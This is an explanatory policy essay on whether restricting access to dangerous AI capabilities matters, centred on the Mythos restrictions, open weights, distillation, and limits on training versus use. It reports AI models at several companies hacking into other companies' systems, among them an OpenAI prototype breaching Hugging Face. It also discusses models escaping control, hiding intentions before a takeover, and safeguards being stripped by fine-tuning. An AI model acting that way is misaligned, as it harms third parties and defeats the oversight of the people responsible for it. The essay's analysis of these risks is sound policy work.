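# Does Restricting Access to a Dangerous AI Capability Still Matter Once the Capability Exists?

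## What does it mean to govern access to a capability that already exists?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to offer it to the public. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

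That decision is an access restriction, meaning a rule or technical measure that limits who can use an existing capability or what they may use it for. Anthropic imposed this one on itself, though its safety policy did not require it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes the general task as deciding which groups should have what kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. People disagree about whether such restrictions can achieve much, because restricting one model does not restrict others. Other developers are working towards the same abilities, and some publish their models for anyone to download.

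Here, a capability is something that people can get a model to do at a stated level of reliability. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Testers asked both models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic re-ran the experiment. In a sense, the capability existed before Mythos did, at a success rate close to zero. People who agree on the test results can still disagree about whether a capability "already exists" if they require different levels of reliability.

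### Weights, and what a developer can do after release

Today's AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights until the network performs well. The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Training produces a very large file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model and alter it.

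Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called *Project Glasswing*. On the programme's page, it attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to a general ability to understand and modify complex programs. The skill of attacking software is not stored in a separate part of the model file, and a developer who wants a model that is excellent at repairing code will probably get one that is also good at breaking it.

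Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them, because the copier pays for storage and transmission but not for training. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest downloadable models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which for now favours well-funded users.

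Much depends, therefore, on who gets the file. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. Users send requests and receive answers, and the weights never leave the provider's control. The organisations in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own service and those of three large cloud companies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (People often call such models "open source", though most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

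After release, the provider of a hosted model can still monitor requests for patterns of abuse and update the model for every user at once when somebody finds a weakness. It can refuse particular requests, both by training the model to decline them and by adding filters outside the model. It can also withdraw access from one customer or from all of them.

A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of this. It cannot see what people do with their copies, and although it can publish an improved version, nobody has to install it. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples is enough to undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models,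 acknowledges that after release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

In practice, a provider's control over a hosted model is real but incomplete, so the contrast with open models is somewhat less clean. Some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override its safeguards this way. Users also find wordings that get past refusals. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has everything that a downloader of an open model has, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

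### Four points at which policy can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI along a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Policymakers can intervene at any point in the chain. The most important points for governing access are creation, possession, distribution and use.

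When training a model, a developer can leave hazardous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering far better than models patched after training, though a user can still supply the missing information while running the model. This approach is better suited to dangerous knowledge, such as details of pathogens, than to skills that develop from ordinary programming.

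The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent in April 2026, makes it an offence to possess a program made or adapted to generate sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The provision did not take effect immediately.

The clearest recent case of governing distribution is the US ban on Mythos. The Trump administration banned access to the model worldwide in June 2026, then lifted the ban at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). The order didn't alter the model, which Anthropic still had, but it changed who else could access it.

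Rules on use limit what people with access to a capability may do with it. The Glasswing terms, for example, allow partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity.

One rule can cover several of these points. The British offence applies to making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator, with defences for crime investigators, the intelligence services and the communications regulator. An internet host that unknowingly stores such a program commits no offence if it removes the program promptly after finding out. Parliament could make the offence this broad because a tool built for this purpose has hardly any legitimate users. Many people have legitimate uses for a model that finds software flaws, however. Defenders need it to find and repair the same flaws that attackers want to exploit, so a ban on possession would take the tool away from both. The argument about models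 like Mythos is therefore mostly about distribution and use.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use a model to cause harm, as when a criminal has it write an attack on a hospital's network. Loss of control occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people who run it. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

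Access restrictions mainly address misuse, because they work by selecting users. Bernardi and colleagues observe that some cases of loss of control need not involve a user at all. In February 2026, about six weeks before publicly announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version before letting its own staff use it widely. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, a danger that no rule about customers could have addressed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticize government policy on the same grounds, arguing that a focus on public deployment misses risks from companies' internal use.

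Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release is worse than closed release in this respect. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence is thin and anyone who downloads a model can run it without monitoring, so the reading offers little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues also mention that a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, in which case misuse would cause the loss of control and access would matter. Still, the case for restricting access rests mainly on misuse, and a restriction that fully prevented misuse could leave the risk of losing control from other causes almost unchanged.

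### One holder, or everyone

An existing capability may be held by a single developer on its own machines, or it may be available for anyone to download. Participants in the debate often say that a capability is "out there" without distinguishing these situations. In the first, every use passes through the developer, which can decide whom to serve, and a government with authority over the developer can give it orders. In the second, an order to the original developer does not affect copies people already have.

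Kembery and colleagues write that "a poor access decision made *anywhere* creates risks *everywhere*", and that the risk lasts indefinitely. Tse and colleagues stress that open release reaches every kind of actor at once, from casual users to well-resourced organisations, with no way to admit some and exclude others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough for open weights.

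How much a restriction can accomplish depends on whether others have already released the capability. Before publishing its two open-weight models, for example, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and compared it with open models that others had already released. On most of the tests, at least one existing model came close to matching it without any such training. Withholding OpenAI's models would therefore have kept little biological capability from anyone.

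Some cases fall between these two. Several rivals may each host a comparable model, so a restriction works only if all of them adopt it. A developer may also move from one situation to the other in steps. When Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered hosted access more broadly, and published the weights last. Z.AI could still have changed course during the early steps.

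Anyone can check whether a capability exists by testing a model, but the claim that it will exist whatever we do is a forecast about what other people will build, publish or steal. That forecast is well supported, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance has fallen steadily. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

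But the forecast, even if correct, leaves open when the capability will arrive, who will have it and how much it will cost to use. Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at under a year, and whether that is long enough depends on what people need to do in that time. People who accept the forecast can also disagree about policy. Anthropic wrote, in the announcement that Willison quotes, that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and took this as a reason to give defenders a head start. A critic could take the same sentence as proof that holding the model back was futile.

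### What "meaningful" could require

People who call a restriction pointless and people who defend it often judge it by different standards. The later sections test restrictions against four standards. From strongest to weakest, a restriction might keep a capability from dangerous actors permanently, delay their access, reduce how many people can use it, or make misuse detectable and reversible.

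Permanent denial is the hardest to achieve because a single failure anywhere, at any time, ends it. A rival could publish an equivalent, a thief could steal the model, or a later, cheaper model could reach the same level. If restricting access is "meaningful" only when denial is permanent, then the forecast that the capability will spread anyway almost completely refutes the case for restriction.

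Delay is a more modest aim, and it is the one Anthropic stated. The company said its eventual goal was to let its users safely deploy models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards. How much a delay helps depends entirely on what people do with it, which varies with the threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead might have been all that defenders of software needed, because they can patch a program quickly. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to produce, so the same few weeks would help very little against a biological threat.

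A restriction can also reduce the number of people able to use a capability without stopping the most determined. When a hosting site takes down a downloadable model, copies survive elsewhere, but Bengio and colleagues still consider the removal a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. How much that helps depends on the threat, since it may do a lot to stop petty criminals but nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. The reduction can be fragile. Tse and colleagues warn that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people who could not have done this themselves.

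The weakest standard allows for some misuse and requires only that someone can notice it and respond. Hosted models meet this standard best, because the provider can examine suspicious requests, close the account and repair the safeguard that failed. The developer of an open-weight model would usually not learn of the misuse. But even the provider of a hosted model cannot take back an attack that the model has already written, or information that a criminal has already stolen with it.

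## Is the real problem that the capability was created?

Those four standards all start from a model that already exists, and some critics think that is the mistake. They argue that once a developer has trained a sufficiently dangerous model, rules about who may use it come too late, and that policymakers should have stopped the training.

The worry is older than today's AI. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but expected that misusing genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics would take little more than knowledge, which individuals could acquire. Some products of these technologies might also copy themselves. Joy thought the only realistic answer was "relinquishment", meaning that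 people should not develop the most dangerous technologies and should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been useful and some have had mixed effects, but humanity may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. "By default" here means in a world that has little capacity to stop individuals before they act, where states struggle to coordinate, and where people have many different motives, a few of them destructive. Bostrom doubted that humanity could or should stop inventing in general, so he examined much stronger policing and global governance as ways to survive a black ball. Unlike Joy, who saw the danger in the discovery itself,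 Bostrom thought it also depended on how many people were free to use the technology, which leaves room for controls on access.

### The case for stopping at training

The version that bears most directly on AI models comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Its author, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks what developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. Set out step by step, the part of his reasoning that concerns finished models runs like this:

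1. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them, and nobody can prove to outsiders that every copy is gone.
2. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few.
3. A government that wants to control the use of a finished model must therefore watch far more machines than one that wants to control training, and must keep watching for as long as a copy might exist.
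4. Some of the gravest harms don't depend on distribution at all. A thief may take the model, its developer may use it recklessly or have it help build a more dangerous successor, or the model may escape its developer's control.
5. Governments should therefore concentrate on preventing anyone from training such a model.

CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an undated article from a European think tank, makes a similar but shorter argument. Developers might build a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately to study it, and then decide not to deploy it. Someone could still steal it from their servers.

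Barnett limits his argument to models he calls "catastrophically dangerous". These models could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He does not put existing systems in this class, and the regime he describes would let people keep running them. Anyone who uses his argument against the restrictions on Mythos therefore has to show either that Mythos belongs in this class or that his reasoning also holds for lesser dangers.

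### Proving that a model is gone

A company can delete a model, but it cannot easily prove that it has. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies in many places, because developers run many instances of a model on different machines and save intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof records would not prove deletion, because an attacker may be able to recover weights from physical traces that a chip gives off while it works. A developer that wanted to keep a secret copy could do this more easily than an outsider.

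Engineers may yet weaken this premise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching taps to every wire that carries data between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a short fingerprint of everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The aim is to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team does for a few months. However, someone would have to install the taps before training began, and the taps would not catch an employee who carried data out on a drive.

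So nobody can verify deletion for now, and how much that matters depends on who needs the proof. Two rival states that agreed to destroy their most dangerous models could not trust each other to have done it. But a company that restricts its customers' access only needs to keep control of the file. A copy might also exist without anyone using it, though that distinction becomes harder to rely on once the developer shares the weights, even with a small group. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted it online. Barnett thinks that authorities might still stop a model from spreading beyond a limited group, though they would struggle to confirm that they had.

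### How many machines a restriction has to reach

Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. If a model was trained on 100,000 chips and runs on eight, the training cluster could run 12,500 copies at once. A government trying to stop all use of such a model would have to find every eight-chip machine that might hold it, in ordinary offices as well as giant data centres.

But this describes a model whose weights are already public, in which case Barnett thinks that preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. If a developer has kept the weights of a dangerous model private, he recommends monitoring what that developer runs and watching for theft. Mythos Preview's weights were private, and the relevant machines belonged to four companies, Anthropic and three cloud providers.

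Within that setting, the tools for controlling use are fairly mature. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does while it runs, and found that fifteen already had their technical basis in commercial use at a major provider. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Controls on the surrounding platform could survive even if someone trained away those inside the model. The ratings are largely one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and gave the same rating for five). Still, the pattern is what one would expect, since a cooperative provider can hold off users of low or medium skill but can't control what a hostile government does with stolen weights.

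In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) also questions whether running a model takes so little computing power. Developers have found that models often do better when they use more computing power on each answer, for example by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that multiplying this computing by ten gains about as much as multiplying the computing used in training by five (ten to the power 0.7). If a dangerous capability appears only when a model uses very large amounts of computing per answer, a few chips could run the model but not produce the capability at a useful speed. Stolen weights would then be worth less, and open weights less dangerous, because anyone using them would still have to pay for the computing behind every answer.

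This would make access restrictions more effective than the creation argument allows, and limits on training less effective. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user spent ten thousand times as much computing on each answer, so a rule based on training alone would miss it. The benefit to access restrictions is limited, because current techniques often reach a point where more computing stops improving the answers. An attacker with one very valuable target may also be willing to pay for a single expensive answer. High running costs are therefore a more reliable way to reduce the number of people who can misuse a model than to stop a rich and determined attacker.

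The demand that a restriction "never end" also applies only if the goal is to deny access permanently. A company that wants only to give defenders a few months' head start can plan for its restriction to end.

### Harm that needs no distribution

The creation argument is most convincing for theft, misuse by the developer and loss of control, because all three can occur before a model has any customers. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally, including a research prototype it never intended to release, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Restricting which customers could use the prototype would not have helped, because it had no customers. OpenAI later deactivated and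 encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. The prototype evidently still exists, which illustrates the difficulty with deletion.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a developer's own use of a model can be riskier than its customers' use. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, for research. Staff may connect these models to the company's code, let them start training runs or have them direct other AI systems. Outside customers get neither these models nor this kind of access. Outsiders also see little of internal use, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test the product.

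Laws cover internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have allowed enforcement only after a company released a system externally. California's law addresses internal use, but it relies on the undefined word "extensively" and has no independent check on what companies report. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for pure scientific research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than twenty legal texts and concluded that most could be read as covering internal deployment because their wording did not limit "deploy" to public release. Regulators may therefore have more authority than they have used so far.

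Automated AI research is the most serious case for Barnett. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might find cheaper ways to train its successors, and it could do so on the developer's own machines. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They also asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

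A state that develops its own models presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 company statement that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Restricting public access would not affect such a model.

This shows that rules about customers miss a large part of the danger, but preventing a capability's creation is not the only way to address that part. Before distributing a model, a developer can limit which employees use it and what systems it can reach, monitor it while it works, and test it before connecting it to anything important. Better containment would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in even if OpenAI had trained the same models. Rules of this kind are also access restrictions, but they apply to the developer's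 own staff and systems, while almost all of the public argument has been about customers.

### What would count as preventing it?

A government can prevent a capability only if it can identify the act that creates it. Barnett admits that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone trains it. His regime therefore limits computing power, which inspectors can measure in advance, rather than capabilities. This is workable but blunt, because dangerous capabilities can come with useful ones. Mythos's skill at attacking software comes with its general skill at programming, so a rule strict enough to prevent the attacks would probably also have prevented a very good programming assistant and whatever repairs defenders made with it.

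A model's capabilities depend on the software around it as well as on its training. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points to the "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, breaks up its tasks and combines its results with those of other models. He reports that a Prague company used a sophisticated harness and a much smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. Writing a harness doesn't require a large data centre. If the report is right, someone can create a dangerous capability from existing models, and a limit on new training runs would not stop them.

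Schneier was writing in June 2026, during the US government's ban. The ban had cut off access to Fable, a more constrained version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. He objected that "the problem isn't any one particular model; it's the general trend". He assumed that rival companies were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. On that assumption, a ban could only delay the problem briefly.

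This applies to one developer's decision to create a model as much as to its decision to distribute one, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to prevent creation. If Anthropic had decided not to train Mythos, the same rivals would still have been a few months behind. Only a limit that covered every developer would change the trend. Barnett would agree, which is why he wants an international agreement rather than decisions about individual models. Schneier thinks the world has no mechanism for such collective action, and instead asks for publicly funded open models and safer harnesses.

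### Limits on creation decay too

The argument is weakest where it moves from "restrictions on a finished model will eventually fail" to "they are not worth having." Suppose criminals could use a new capability to do the same amount of damage each month until defenders repaired the software it attacks, which takes ten months. If criminals get the capability on the first day, they have ten months to use it. If a restriction holds them off for six months while defenders work, they have four. The restriction prevents 60% of the damage even though it eventually fails completely. But if defenders don't start the repairs until the restriction fails, criminals still get ten months, and the damage is only postponed. Schneier makes the same point more generally when he writes that a delay might be useful if people used it to decide what to do.

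Limits on training need this defence as well, because they also become less effective over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out the regime Barnett has in mind, would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require official approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. But researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, and Barnett cites estimates that these cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that now needs 10^24 operations would drop below the monitored range in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in under fourteen months at the faster rate.

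The proposal acknowledges part of this, warning that models trained at the legal limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", as methods improve. Barnett lists cheaper training among the ways that governments could lose control, and considers it "almost impossible" to reverse, like the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits and inspecting smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks limits based on computing would probably become unworkable. He expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months, perhaps by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them about their work.

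So the objection that a control must cover ever more machines and can never end applies to both kinds of control. Barnett replies that governments should act early because nobody can see the point of no return in advance, some of the changes are irreversible, and the measures he wants now are fairly cheap. They include tracking advanced chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and talks between the United States and China. These measures would keep open the option of halting development without halting it now.

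That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not support the contrast between the two kinds of control. Acting early also helps to restrict access, since a company can withhold a model's weights only before it publishes them. Limits on training, like limits on access, only cause delay, so whatever value delay has counts for both. They should be compared by how long a delay each causes, whom it delays, and what its drawbacks are.

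On those terms, the great advantage of limits on training at present is that the largest training runs take place in relatively few data centres, using chips from a handful of factories. But such limits are harder to achieve politically than restrictions on access, which Anthropic imposed on Mythos without asking anyone. A global limit on training needs rival powers to accept intrusive inspections, and Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to do so today.

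### Three conclusions from the same concession

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that access controls leak. Barnett and the supporters of a ban on superintelligence conclude that governments should stop dangerous models from being created, while advocates of open models conclude that governments should not try to restrict them. Others would prepare in whatever time there is.

The first conclusion has reached Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment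 of humanity. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach human performance. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to twenty years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, mainly cites recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. The argument that creation is the real problem is strongest for harms like these, which come from inside developers. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass.

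The bill also shows how hard it is to rely on prevention alone. The new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but if Barnett is right about deletion, it could not confirm that the destruction it ordered had happened.

Well over a hundred technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter opposing a ban on open-weight models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but add that attackers can breach closed models too. They argue that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers will have advanced AI anyway, and that a broad community is better at finding flaws than a few companies are. This is a reason to keep capable models widely available, but it assumes that defenders gain at least as much from them as attackers do. Amodei, in the Anthropic statement,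 also opposes a ban on open weights but rejects that assumption. He fears that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence could take years.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, draws a different conclusion from the same leaks. In a 2025 essay, "Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse", she argued that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading becomes less practical as they get cheaper. She calls the period before they are common an "adaptation buffer" and argued that society should use it to become less vulnerable.

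These camps disagree about what will happen after a control fails. People can learn from a first serious harm that is survivable and visible, but they have to act before one that is neither. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but quick to react to them, so campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He says an AI takeover qualifies, because a sufficiently intelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking does not, because the damage would be limited and governments would respond. He thinks bioterrorism probably does not qualify either, but admits that AI might improve so fast, and attacks be so rare, that no small attack comes before a catastrophic one.

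The sorting is useful even to people who dislike his willingness to accept the early victims. It suggests that the argument that creation is the real problem is strong for models that might escape human control or build dangerous successors, plausible for biology, and weak for software attacks, which the Mythos restrictions were mainly meant to prevent.

### What to do about a model that already exists

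Even someone who wishes that nobody had trained a dangerous model needs a policy for it afterwards, and Barnett proposes one. Monitoring of the developer should start at once, so that others know how it is using the model, and surveillance for theft should continue. Monitors could look for particular prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. To learn that such a model exists, governments would need mandatory reports of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly permanent inspectors inside AI companies. Most of these measures control who uses an existing capability and for what. Barnett expects them to be expensive and unreliable, but still recommends them.

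Limiting access to one model can also slow the creation of the next. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. Anthropic claims in its statement that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and the companies behind the open-weights letter defend distillation as a normal technique. But distillation requires answers from the stronger model, so a provider that limits who can query its model also limits who can copy the model's abilities this way.

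Slower development also gives people more time to deal with each new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a long-standing advocate of rapid progress, said after the Hugging Face incident that developers might have to pace their work so that society has time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On this view, slowing development would serve little purpose unless people used the time to prepare.

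The two policies can still compete for political support. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander advises leaving open-weight misuse to the ordinary political process and saving scarce influence for the danger of a takeover. Being able to restrict a model later may also make it easier to justify training it now. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Under that wording, a company can keep its promise by delaying a release while it continues to train more powerful models and use them internally, where the delay does nothing to make them safer.

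## How quickly does a capability spread after one developer has it?

A restriction delays people only until they can get the same capability elsewhere. Researchers usually measure this delay as a capability lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag for cyberattack skills between four and seven months. But capabilities spread through several channels at different speeds, and a policy that slows one channel may not slow the others.

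### Rivals who build it themselves

The most obvious way for a capability to spread is for a rival to train an equally good model. The leading companies use similar methods and chips, and once one of them announces a new ability, the rest know that it is achievable and are often nearly there already. In 2026 there was hardly any lag among the leading American companies in cyber capabilities, which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested in leading models since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps it had seen in April 2026. By late June OpenAI had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported.

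Followers with less money take longer, but they don't have to repeat the whole process. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, which is usually the expensive part. In "post-training", the model then practises particular kinds of task, and the developer reinforces whatever works. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that GLM-5.3, released in August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. Z.AI had let the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hacking suits this because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked.

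### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems of the day. A fixed-capability target covers every model with a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, however old or cheap those models become. The distinction matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets cheaper.

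Suppose training a model that can carry out a certain kind of attack costs $100 million today, and better methods divide that cost by three each year. After *t* years, it would cost $100 million divided by 3^*t*. Barnett's estimates of this yearly factor range from 3 to 60, so the table also gives results for 60 and for a figure in between.

| Time from now | Cost if methods improve 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
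|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $33 million | $10 million | $1.7 million |
| 2 years | $11 million | $1 million | $28,000 |
| 3 years | $3.7 million | $100,000 | $460 |

The cost falls to $100,000, which a criminal group could afford, in a little over six years at the slowest rate and about twenty months at the fastest. The table leaves out cheaper chips, which would make the cost fall faster, and the wages and failed experiments behind a successful training run, which would add to the cost.

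The estimates differ so much partly because researchers define matching an older model differently. Some measure how much computing it takes to predict text equally well. Others measure how much it takes to pass the same test of programming or reasoning, and post-training can raise those scores a great deal without making the model much better at predicting text. Researchers also differ in which reductions in computing they count. A developer that trains on examples written by a stronger model needs less computing, but some of that reduction depends on the computing already used to train the stronger model. Some methods also help large models far more than small ones, so an experiment on small models can miss most of the gain. Many companies don't publish how much computing they used, so researchers often have to estimate that too.

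Even the low estimate is fast for policymakers. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She therefore considers chip export controls hopeless for stopping somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can train the next leading model.

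Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases. But defenders have to deploy the better models, and an attacker needs only one target that hasn't done so.

### Copying from the stronger model

A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many requests, discarding the bad answers and training its own model on the rest. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. Stanford researchers demonstrated this publicly in 2023, when they spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca imitated the larger model's style well but was far less capable.

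The recent cases are mostly accusations. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. Fable came out on 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so if he is right, the copying took about five weeks at most. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.AI, did not respond. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because models can pick up each other's phrasing from text that users have posted online.

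People also disagree about how much capability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. The Decoder suggests why distillation might transfer some skills better than others. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone who collects Claude's answers gets plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). A distilled model could then do well on ordinary tests and badly on hacking. If this hypothesis is right, safeguards on a hosted model limit what copiers can learn from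 it as well as what its users can do with it.

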